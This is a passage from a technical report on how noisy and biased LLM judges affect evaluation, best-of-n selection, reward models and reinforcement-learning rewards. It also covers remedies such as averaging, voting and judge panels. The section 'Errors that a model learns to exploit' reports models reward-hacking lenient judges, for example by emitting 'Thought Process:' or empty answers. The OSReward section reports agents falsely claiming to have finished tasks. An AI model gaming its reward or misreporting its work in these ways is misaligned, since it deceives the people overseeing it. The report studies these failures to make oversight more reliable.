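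These scores give two variances. The variance among repeated scores of one response is the judge's noise. The variance among the responses to one prompt, when the judge scores each of them once, contains both noise and stable differences. Subtracting gives the stable part, and the signal-to-noise ratio follows:

$\text{SNR}^2 = \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{single scores}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} - 1$

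If single scores have a variance of 0.50 within a group and repeated scores of the same response have a variance of 0.25, the remaining 0.25 is stable variance. The ratio of the stable standard deviation to the noise standard deviation is then 1, and the reliability is 0.5. A ratio of 2 means the stable variance is four times the noise variance, which gives a reliability of 0.8.

Chen and colleagues report that the ratio predicted whether a reward would go up during training, although they call it an imperfect diagnostic. They used it to reject bad combinations of judge model, prompt, reasoning effort and number of criteria per call, but did not try to maximize it. They also replaced single overall scores with four to six separate criteria. They reasoned that an overall score forces the judge to trade off several qualities, which it may do differently on each run.

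A judge that consistently favoured long answers would still pass the test, and the rewards it gave would probably rise during training as the answers grew longer. The Thomson team therefore also compared its judges' scores with subject experts' views.

The test matters because training normally scores each response only once. In the first reinforcement learning stage of the larger Thomson model, 208 GPUs did the training and 32 ran the judges. If those 32 were fully busy, averaging four judgments per response at the same speed would take 96 more GPUs, increasing the total by 40 percent.

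### When the layout of a response changes its reward

Zheng and colleagues compared how much judges' scores for group travel plans varied from run to run with how much they varied because of a plan's wording and layout. They prepared 60 plans for groups of two to eight travellers and made 55 versions of each, changing the wording, the formatting or the order in which the plan discussed the travellers. Every version kept the same itinerary and met the same travellers' needs. Three judges scored each version from 1 to 10 at temperature zero, and scored the original five times.

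For medium and good plans for eight travellers, the average variance in scores was 0.42 across identical repeats and 1.10 across versions of the same plan. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same score on every repeat, but its scores for different versions of these plans had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points. Its score for one plan rose from 3.5 to 5.5 when the sections on three travellers appeared in a different order.

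The formula for the correct sign treats these shifts as random errors, which is reasonable at the start of training, when section order varies by accident. But the model being trained chooses the order. If the judge reliably gives higher scores to plans that discuss one kind of traveller first, those plans will get positive advantages, and the model will learn to put that kind of traveller first.

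The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model with four rewards and tested it on 650 new tasks. Their own method scores each traveller's satisfaction separately and combines the scores with weights fixed in advance.

| Reward used in training | Variance across versions, eight travellers | Group utility after training | Fairness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 1.57 | 6.50 | 46.4 |
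| Fixed rubric | 0.82 | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Checklist | 2.22 | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| Separate scores, fixed weights | 0.75 | 7.07 | 49.8 |
| No reinforcement learning | | 6.17 | 48.1 |

The steadiest reward produced the best model, but the rest of the table gives reason to doubt Zheng and colleagues' explanation that lower noise was the cause. The rubric had about half the variance of the overall score, yet training on it produced a model with lower utility. The winning reward also checked facts with tools and gave extra weight to travellers whose needs were hard to meet. Either change could have raised utility and fairness even if the noise had stayed the same.

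### Choosing the best of several responses

Developers also use judges without training anything. In best-of-n selection, a model writes $n$ responses and the software keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose a model writes 16 responses whose quality follows a normal distribution, and the judge's noise has the same standard deviation as quality. The best of the 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting with a perfect judge would raise average quality by that amount.

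The noisy scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the winning score is on average 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50, above the mean. Half of the variance in the scores comes from quality, so on average half of that lead does too. The chosen response is on average 1.25 better than the mean, and its score overstates its quality by the remaining 1.25.

| Judge | Quality of the chosen response | Its score | Overstatement |
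|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Random noise, one judgment each | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Random noise, average of four judgments each | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.39 |
| Fixed bias as variable as quality, any number of judgments | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

In the last row, the judge has no random noise but consistently rewards something unrelated to quality, such as length. The loss is the same as with one noisy judgment, and repeating the judgment doesn't reduce it. Scoring the winning response again distinguishes the two cases. With random noise, the new score averages 1.25, the response's true quality, while the biased judge returns 2.50 again.

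If the judge scores some responses less consistently than others, selection also favours those responses, because they are more likely to get an unusually high score.

A judge can do much worse than the one in this example. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (July 2026), Kim had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into HTML. The model then scored each result from 0 to 100, listed its errors and revised it, until each table had eight versions. A separate program scored how closely each version matched a reference table, from 0 to 1.

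Even at temperature zero, three repeated scores were all equal only 68.6 percent of the time. The rankings of a table's versions were hardly reproducible. Their agreement across repeated scorings (Kendall's W) was 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings. If that figure also comes from three runs, unrelated rankings would average about 0.33.

| Version kept | Change from first version, financial tables | Change from first version, mixed documents |
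|---|---|---|
| Random choice of the eight | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Highest judge score, ties broken at random | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| Closest to the reference | +0.019 | +0.026 |

On the financial tables, picking the version with the highest score was no better than picking at random, and keeping the first version worked better than either. Ties were part of the problem, because the judge gave both versions the same score in 49 percent of the pairs whose versions differed, and in 42 percent of the pairs in which one version was clearly closer to the reference.

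Averaging more scores would probably not have fixed the judge, because it also applied the wrong standard. The reference tables put section labels in ordinary cells, but the judge sometimes flagged this as an error, and the model then turned the label into a wide merged heading. Five judge configurations, including larger models from other companies, were also unreliable for choosing between versions.

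Selection worked much better in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a study of medical and scientific questions. Two judges picked responses that beat a single response in all 32 settings. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with four responses to 17.2 points with 40. The gain grew by a factor of 2.2, close to the 2.1 expected for a normal distribution, where the best of 40 is 2.1 times as far above the mean as the best of four, whatever the noise level.

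The judges in this study had a list of specific criteria for each question, while Kim's judges had only the picture and the HTML. GPT-OSS-120B, the grader that measured the gains, also used the criteria and is a larger model from the same family as one of the two judges. If the grader and that judge share a bias, the bias would count as a gain in quality.

A judge's overall correlation with quality poorly predicts how well it will select among responses to the same prompt. Under the normal model, the share of the possible gain that selection captures equals the correlation between score and quality among those responses, which is 0.71 in the 16-response example. Kim cites a study by Landesberg in which a judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with quality, but selecting by them captured only 21 percent of the possible gain. That judge was better at telling easy prompts from hard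 ones than at ranking responses to one prompt, and its scores often tied. Having it compare responses in pairs raised the share captured to 61 percent.

### Finer scores and steadier scores

Zhang and colleagues also used their judges as rewards in GRPO, so we can compare how repeatable a judge is with how well it works for training. They trained two small models, sampling eight responses per question. In one version of the reward, the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in another it scored each from 0 to 10.

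The 0–10 scores produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the differences were small. For example, one model's result rose from 0.557 to 0.589 on research questions and from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench. The finer scale reduced ties in all eight settings, so more groups provided a training signal, and it made repeated verdicts agree more often in seven of them.

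With the 0–10 scale, GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger judge, matched the reference labels less often in all four settings, yet training on its scores usually produced better models. Fewer ties and less noise can therefore improve a reward more than somewhat lower accuracy harms it, at least when the model doesn't learn to exploit the judge's errors.

However, repeatability alone did not predict the result. Judges that gave only a verdict were the most repeatable, but training with them produced the best model in only three of 16 settings. Training with judges that gave a verdict followed by a critique produced the best model in 12. A critique written after the verdict cannot change it, so the advantage must come from the different instructions, any reasoning the judge did before answering, or chance.

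Marking all the criteria in one call saved money, but repeated verdicts agreed less often in seven of eight settings, ties became more common in seven, and the resulting model was better in only six of 16 comparisons.

### Noise in the labels for a trained scorer

A trained scorer has little random error of its own, but it can inherit errors from its labels. Developers often have a judge choose the better response in thousands of pairs and then train the scorer on those choices. If the judge compares two noisy scores, and the true gap between the responses equals the standard deviation of the noise, it picks the better response 76 percent of the time. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives a formula for comparing a single score for one response with the average of $n$ scores for the other:

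$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$

$\Delta$ is the true gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging four scores on one side raises the chance to 81 percent. Averaging more scores on that side can't raise it above 84 percent, because the other side is still a single noisy score. Averaging four scores on both sides would raise it to 92 percent.

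To see what wrong choices do to the scorer, suppose that a careful judge would choose response A with probability $p$, and that noise reverses each choice with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that the label says A is then

$\tilde{p} = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, so the gap between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that one is labeled better than the other. Suppose 20 percent of the choices are reversed, so two runs on a clear pair disagree about 32 percent of the time. If response A should win 99 percent of the time, it now wins 79 percent, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.35 instead of 4.60. For a close pair, 60 percent becomes 56 percent, and the gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24.

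The ranking stays the same in both cases as long as noise reverses fewer than half of the choices. But the scorer rates excellent responses only slightly above poor ones, and it needs about 2.8 times as many labels to learn a small preference with the same precision. Real judges reverse close choices more often than clear ones, so in practice noise does more damage to close pairs.

With enough labels, the judge's random reversals cancel out, and the scorer can be more accurate than any single verdict it learned from. If there are too few, the scorer may learn from a few labels that happen to be wrong that a certain phrase is good, and it will then reward that phrase every time. The judge's random error has then become systematic error in the scorer, and only training another scorer on fresh labels would reveal it. Consistent errors in the labels, such as a position bias when the new model's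 response always comes second, don't cancel out even with many labels.

### Does random error average out over training?

Most experiments on noisy rewards use mathematics or programming, because a program can check the answers. Researchers corrupt the rewards during training and then measure the model's true accuracy.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the theory is simple. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad responses and wrongly rejects 20 percent of good ones. Bad responses then earn 0.1 on average and good ones 0.8, so the difference between them is 0.7 instead of 1. In general it is

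$J = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether such noise changes only the speed of learning or also its final result. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it predicts that learning slows in proportion to the fall in $J$, stops when $J$ is zero and reverses when $J$ is negative. Slower learning produces a worse model when the training run has a fixed length. In the paper's programming experiments, a model trained with accurate rewards scored 20.8. With $J$ at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

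The strongest case that training can tolerate noisy rewards comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models on short Python problems, reversed some of the test results during training, and then scored the models using the true results. The table shows the best scores for Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 before training.

| Reward during training | Best score |
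|---|---|
| Correct test results | 0.900 |
| Every result reversed for 10% of groups | 0.891 |
| Every result reversed for 10% of responses | 0.864 |
| 10% of individual results reversed | 0.854 |
| A 30-billion-parameter judge predicts the results | 0.871 |
| A 4-billion-parameter judge predicts the results | 0.704 |

Reversing all the scores in a group did little harm. Even when 30 percent of groups were reversed, the average late in training fell by only about two points. This is because reversing a group's scores also reverses its advantages, so if it happens 10 percent of the time, the average advantage is 80 percent of its correct value and keeps the correct sign.

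Separate errors on single responses did more damage. If all eight responses in a group are correct, their scores are equal and the model doesn't change, whether the rewards are accurate or reversed for the whole group. But if noise turns one score into a zero, that correct response gets an advantage of −2.65, which pushes the model very strongly against it. At a 10 percent error rate, 57 percent of such groups contain at least one of these errors.

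A prompted judge scores each response in a separate call, so its random errors resemble these separate reversals more than the harmless group reversals in the paper's headline result. The evidence is limited because most settings in the table had only one or two training runs. The difference between the two judges also shows that the choice of judge can matter more than 10 percent random noise, although the judges' errors differed in type as well as number.

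Gupta and Joshi describe other results that vary widely. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test when researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent with no reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent of the questions were reversed. In another study, independent reversals lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, though part of that loss may have come from the researchers' training settings.

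*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. With 50 percent wrong labels, five newer algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO. On difficult competition problems, the models began to deteriorate after 400 steps, while a model trained on correct labels kept improving. The researchers used the model's own seemingly wrong answers as labels and found on checking that 16.4 percent were correct. Experiments that skip this check may therefore use less noise than they report and make training look more robust than it is.

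*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used similar labels and found that models tolerated more errors. Results stayed close to normal in most settings when up to 30 percent of the labels were wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70 percent in mathematics and science, but their results on graph problems worsened at 50 percent, as did those of Llama models.

These two studies test the effect of wrong answer keys, which differs from that of a judge's run-to-run variation. A wrong key gives the same wrong reward every time the question comes up, so training can't average out the error. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) adds that a wrong answer is reinforced only if the model can produce it. If the model never does, all its responses to the question fail and it learns nothing from them. Using a model's own frequent mistakes as labels is therefore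 an especially harsh test.

Truly random errors cancel in the long run if the judge is right more often than chance, but they lower accuracy in a training run of limited length. How much they lower it depends on the model and on whether the errors affect whole groups of responses or single responses.

### Errors that a model learns to exploit

Systematic errors can do far more damage than random ones at the same error rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira et al., 2026) tested different patterns of error in a checker for arithmetic problems. Consistently rejecting some correct answers had much the same effect as random noise, but consistently accepting some wrong answers could stop the model being trained from improving or make it collapse. The overall error rate did not predict which would happen.

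Gupta and Joshi report that the model solved 85.6 percent of the problems when trained with an accurate checker. That fell to 0.6 percent when the checker wrongly accepted responses with the trigger "python". When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", the model levelled off at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop, because using it did not earn enough reward.

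Whether a model learns to exploit a judge's error therefore depends on whether it occasionally produces the trigger, which gives training something to reinforce, and whether the trigger earns more reward than an honest attempt. An inconsistent bias rewards the trigger less often, so it may be less dangerous, at least on problems the model can usually solve. On hard problems, where honest attempts mostly fail, a trigger that works half the time could still be the best way to earn reward.

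Language-model judges have biases of this kind. In one surveyed study, a judge tended to accept responses that merely began like reasoning, and by the end of training 94 percent of the trained model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

The usual measures of accuracy can hide the direction of a judge's errors. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges that decided whether cited sources supported 624 claims. Their F1 scores on this question were statistically indistinguishable, but some judges accepted many more bad citations, while others rejected more good ones. The study did not use these judges to train a model, but the arithmetic experiments suggest that the lenient ones would be riskier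 as rewards, because a model can learn to produce whatever they wrongly accept.

Some developers avoid the problem by not using judges as rewards. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained models to write and answer peer reviews. They argued that different judges and prompts give inconsistent rewards and make training unstable, so they instead rewarded similarity to real reviews and the use of citations that matched the model's search records. This argument is a reason for their design, not a measured result. A similarity score can also have exploitable errors.

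A judge can also make more errors as the model it grades improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without reference answers caught 68 percent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a strong one. Developers who test a judge only on responses from the start of training would miss this, so they need to repeat the test on the model's current outputs.

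## Reducing inconsistency by repeating, averaging and combining judges

A developer whose judge is too noisy for a gate or a training run can pay for more verdicts, but some remedies cost almost nothing and are worth trying first. The table lists the main remedies, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | Extra cost | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over the judge's score probabilities | None | Ties, and chance in the choice of the final score |
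| Adding a criterion to the instructions | A few words per call | Vagueness about what to judge |
| Repeating one judge and taking a vote or an average | More output, and often more input | Random error |
| Letting the judge reason for longer | More output | Some mistakes, mainly those of weak judges |
| Combining different judges | A set of calls to each model | Errors that the judges do not share |

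None of these methods removes a bias that every run and every judge has in common.

### Reading an average from a single call

When a judge is about to write a score, the model has already computed a probability for each score on the scale. The software normally keeps one score and discards the rest. If the provider returns the probabilities, a developer can calculate the average score without calling the judge again:

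$\text{mean score} = \sum_s s\,P(s)$

Suppose a judge has a 60 percent chance of giving response X an 8 and a 40 percent chance of giving it a 9, while response Y has a 90 percent chance of an 8 and a 10 percent chance of a 7. At temperature zero, the judge gives both an 8. The mean scores are 8.4 for X and 7.9 for Y, so X ranks higher when the means are compared.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean with the most likely score on pairs of responses that people had already judged. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored each response alone and gave no explanation, using the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of judges, from 84.0 to 88.0 percent. For the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2 to 79.3 percent.

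Breaking ties accounts for about 3.7 of the 4.0 points of this improvement. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 17 percent of the pairs. The study counted these ties as half right, whereas the mean favoured the right response in 72 percent of them.

The method usually worked better when the judge did not write an explanation first. When GPT-4o wrote one, the spread of its score probabilities fell by more than half, because the explanation had already largely determined the score. Capturing the uncertainty in the reasoning then requires running the judge repeatedly.

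The models in that study are old, and newer ones often don't provide the probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 models, for example, don't provide them when reasoning is on. Open models still do, and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the probabilities that Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B assign to scores from 1 to 5. Zhu and Zhang also obtained probabilities from a public service by turning off the model's thinking.

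Probabilities can contain systematic errors too. Zhu and Zhang had a judge answer A or B to predict whether a partly finished solution would turn out right. When they swapped the meanings of the letters, the median correlation between the two rankings of the same solutions by probability was only 0.21. They later asked every question both ways and averaged the answers.

An average can also hide a split between high and low scores. On some items, Gemma-4-31B put most of its probability at the two ends of the scale. The mean could then be 3 out of 5 even though the judge hardly ever gives a 3, so it helps to record the spread as well.

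### Asking a more specific question

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested several inexpensive remedies on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each example has a question and four responses, one of them correct. The judge scores each response from 1 to 10 and gets the example right only if the correct response scores higher than the other three.

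One remedy was to add a sentence to the judge's instructions that was specific to each type of question. For mathematics, the sentence told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. When GPT-5.4 scored each response once, adding these sentences raised its accuracy from 71.7 to 74.7 percent at almost no cost.

With the extra sentence, the judge separated the responses better, and ties fell from 20.4 to 17.4 percent of examples. The sentence did not make repeated scores steadier, as their standard deviation stayed at about 0.3 points.

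The benefit also depended on the judge. GPT-5.4's accuracy in mathematics rose by 12 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 7. When the researchers averaged eight scores per response, the added sentence lowered Sonnet's accuracy in mathematics from 89.0 to 75.3 percent, although its overall accuracy rose slightly. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, even with only 183 mathematics questions. A developer should therefore test a new criterion on labelled examples with the judge that will use it.

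### Majority votes

Suppose a judge gives its more common verdict on an item with probability $p$ on each run. If the runs are independent and $n$ is odd, the chance that a majority of $n$ runs gives that verdict is

$P(\text{majority}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$

| Chance of the usual verdict on one run | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
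| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Majority voting helps least on the items where single runs disagree most. A majority vote of five runs gives the usual verdict 94 percent of the time when a single run gives it 80 percent of the time, but only 59 percent of the time when a single run gives it 55 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent takes 15 votes for the log-file transcript, which has a 70 percent chance of a pass, and about 270 votes for an item at 55 percent.

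Majority voting makes a judge less accurate on items where its most common verdict is wrong. If a judge is right about an item on 40 percent of runs, the majority verdict from five runs is right 32 percent of the time, and the majority verdict from 11 runs only 25 percent.

Yagubyan measured how quickly votes settle by drawing smaller samples from the 50 comparisons on each question. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6 percent of the time. Reaching 90 percent on average took three votes, and reaching 95 percent took 11.

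Reaching 95 percent took 11 votes because the instability was concentrated in about half the questions. If every question had been equally unstable, three votes would have been enough. The 14 stable questions needed three votes to reach 95 percent. The other 15 needed 15 votes to reach 90 percent and were still below 95 percent after 50.

This test compared results with the judge's own majority verdict, and the data don't show whether that verdict was right. Yagubyan nevertheless calls the remaining mismatches "incorrect" outcomes, which makes 11 votes appear to leave an error rate of 5 percent. The true error rate could be much higher. Some of the votes also served to average out position bias, because response order varied between runs.

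Yagubyan recommends at least ten runs at temperature zero, but the curve comes from runs at temperature 1. At temperature zero, repeated runs may be nearly identical. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) points out that nearly identical runs give little or no information about how variable the judge is.

### Averaging scores

When a judge gives scores, averaging them keeps more information than taking a vote. Lail and Markham averaged up to eight scores for each response at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of examples that three OpenAI models got right, and what eight scores cost compared with one score per response from GPT-5.4.

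| Judge | One score | Average of two | Average of three | Average of five | Average of eight | Cost of eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% | 0.4× |

Averaging three scores gave about two-thirds of the improvement that averaging eight did. Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the researchers requested them together and paid for the prompt once. The average of eight scores from the smallest model was about as accurate as one score from the largest, and cost less than half as much.

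The best result, 85.8 percent, came from Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight scores and the added criterion, at 1.3 times the cost of the single GPT-5.4 score. Lail and Markham describe this as a gain of 13.5 points over a single score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so part of the gain may come from the change of model.

The rule that ties count as wrong also makes averaging look more effective. Averaging eight scores cut GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4 percent of examples to 4.5 percent. If every tie had been between the correct response and one other, breaking ties by coin toss would have given an accuracy of about 82 percent with one score and 84 percent with eight, a gain of two points instead of ten. The real gain is probably between two and ten points, because some ties must have involved more responses or left out the correct one.

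Random variation between scores can make averaging more useful. At temperature zero, a judge limited to whole numbers may give two responses an 8 every time. At a higher temperature, it may give a 9 to one more often than to the other, so that response gets a higher average. In the experiment, temperature hardly affected the accuracy of single scores, but averaging eight scores raised accuracy by 9.8 points at a temperature of 1 and by 4.6 points at zero. A developer who plans to average scores therefore has a reason to use a temperature above zero.

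These results come from models with reasoning turned off and from fairly short responses. Reasoning might reduce the noise, leaving less for averaging to remove.

### Letting the judge think for longer

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested longer reasoning on a task close to monitoring. Its benchmark has 1,019 records of agents operating websites, phones and desktop computers. Human annotators decided whether each agent had completed its task, and 27 models then made the same judgment from the agent's text and its last few screenshots.

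More thinking raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for the weakest judge in this part of the study, a small Qwen model, but by only 0.4 points for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0 percent at medium effort to 90.4 percent at the highest setting tested.

Rerunning the same judge at a temperature of 0.7 changed 6 to 9 percent of its verdicts but hardly changed its overall accuracy. Sun and colleagues use this rate of changed verdicts as a baseline for their other experiments. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered 5 to 7 percent of verdicts, no more than rerunning it would. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions altered 22.7 percent, so that change clearly had an effect beyond run-to-run inconsistency.

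The judges' most serious fault was a systematic tendency to accept unfinished tasks as finished. This was the most common error for every judge and accounted for about two-thirds of all errors. In many of these cases, the agent had claimed success at the end.

### Panels of different judges

A panel of different models can cancel errors that are particular to one of them. How well this works depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same items. If every judge's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have correlation $r$, the variance of the average of $n$ judges is

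$\dfrac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\,r\bigr)$

A panel of independent judges with the same variance would have this many members:

$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent judges (5/3.4). With that correlation, a panel of any size counts as less than about 1.7 (1/0.6). The formula also covers repeated runs of one judge, whose errors relative to the truth are usually highly correlated.

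Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges, most of them from 2025 or earlier. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Five judges would have been equivalent to 2.0.

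The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. On three other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

Agreement among all nine judges was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if their errors were independent. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, compared with about 0.02 percent expected from independent errors. In about half of these errors, the models called harmless pairs contradictions, so some of the errors may reflect a different understanding of the labels.

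More elaborate ways of combining the votes helped little. Weighting the judges by their accuracy added 0.2 points on the main task, even though it used the answer key. Choosing models from different companies did not prevent similar errors either. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies.

The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because nobody knows which judge is best without labelled examples. The nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5 percent, so the panel was 4.5 points better, on average, than a judge picked at random. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for an overseer without labels, though one with a few hundred labelled items may do better by using them to choose a single judge.

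### Strong judges make more of the same mistakes

More capable models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several panels choose the better response in each of the same 400 pairs from RewardBench 2.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
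| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was the most accurate, although its errors were the least independent. The effective number measures how much averaging reduces the variance of a panel's errors, not how good the judges are, so a developer who chose a panel by this number alone would have picked a much worse one. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71 percent against 68 percent for the three frontier judges.

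Ignoring shared errors also leads to overconfident comparisons between systems. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the ten open judges significantly preferred one set of responses. The result was significant in 79 percent of the samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52 percent when they counted each pair once. It is safer to combine the votes on each item and then calculate the uncertainty from the number of items.

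OSReward also found, in agent monitoring, that a majority vote of three top judges was about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge, at several times the cost. If three judges were each right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 97 percent of the time.

Sun and colleagues also report that on 99 percent of the records, at least one judge in their pool gave the right verdict. That figure alone is little evidence that a better way of combining the judges would improve accuracy, because a pool with one judge that passed everything and another that failed everything would reach 100 percent.

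### A panel that did not beat its best members

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a preregistered test with recent models. Five judges from three companies compared pairs of responses to 4,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, with each pair shown in both orders. The responses came from nine systems, and one user had already voted on each pair. The researchers then ranked the nine systems by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes.

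| Judge | Rank correlation with human votes | Pairs of systems in a different order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 |
| Majority of all five | 0.778 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 |

The panel's majority vote did better than three of its members but worse than the other two. It trailed the best judges by only two pairs of systems, so the result is not strong evidence that panels are worse. It does show that three judges far from the human ranking can outweigh two close to it.

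The votes record what users liked, which may differ from what was correct. Han and Kim ran GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. More verdicts would not have helped much. On 16 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, Luna's verdicts did not reliably recover that preference at any sample size they tried, up to 100.

Using a second judge as a check worked only in some cases. On its own, Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of those 23 pairs, and seven of the 14 matched the human preference. When Haiku had to reach the same conclusion, eight pairs still had a conclusion and seven of those were right, but the other 15 had none. Requiring Haiku and Gemini to agree removed no errors, because both were right on the same 22 pairs and wrong on the same one.

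Haiku, Luna and Gemini all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8 percent of the individual comparisons for which all three named a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5 percent. The gap between these figures overstates the judges' shared bias, because when a user votes for the worse response, every good judge disagrees with the vote.

### Ties that no number of runs can break

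Averaging can separate two items only if the judge's average scores for them differ. Suppose the averages differ by $g$ and single scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. To put the two items in the right order 95 percent of the time, the number of scores needed for each is about

$n \approx \dfrac{5.4\,\sigma^2}{g^2}$

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, reliably ordering two items by their average scores takes 8 scores per item when the gap between them is half a point, about 195 when it is 0.1, and about 19,500 when it is 0.01. If the gap is zero, either item is equally likely to have the higher average, however many scores are collected.

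Zhu and Zhang ran into this problem with their worked arithmetic solutions, many of which the judge rated almost identically. They simulated a judge that gave repeated yes-or-no verdicts on each solution, and used the share of "yes" verdicts to rank the four solutions to each task. They tested whether a second set of verdicts would give nearly the same rankings, with a median correlation of at least 0.90. They ran the simulation 500 times for each sample size.

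| Verdicts per measurement | Standard error of the share, at 50% | Typical correlation between rankings | Simulations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.157 | 0.33 | 0 of 500 |
| 32 | 0.086 | 0.28 | 0 of 500 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0 of 500 |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.57 | 0 of 500 |

The three other sample sizes tested also produced no passes. The largest design would have needed 748,000 calls. The estimates of each solution's share became seven times more precise, but at least two solutions were exactly tied in about a third of the tasks, and most of the other gaps were far too small to detect.

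The judge had no preference between these tied items, unlike in Lail and Markham's experiment, where averaging broke ties by revealing a preference that whole-number scores had hidden. An overseer can tell the two situations apart by averaging two separate batches of scores. If the batches keep ranking the items differently as they grow, it is better to report a tie than to keep running the judge.

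Averaging works much better when most of the gaps between candidates are real. Zhu and Zhang ran another simulation based on their 100 repeated ranking requests, combining several rankings by adding up each candidate's positions. Two rankings from single calls matched completely about 80 percent of the time. Two combined rankings did so 94 percent of the time with three calls each, 98 percent with five and 99.9 percent with nine.

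### Spending more on unclear items

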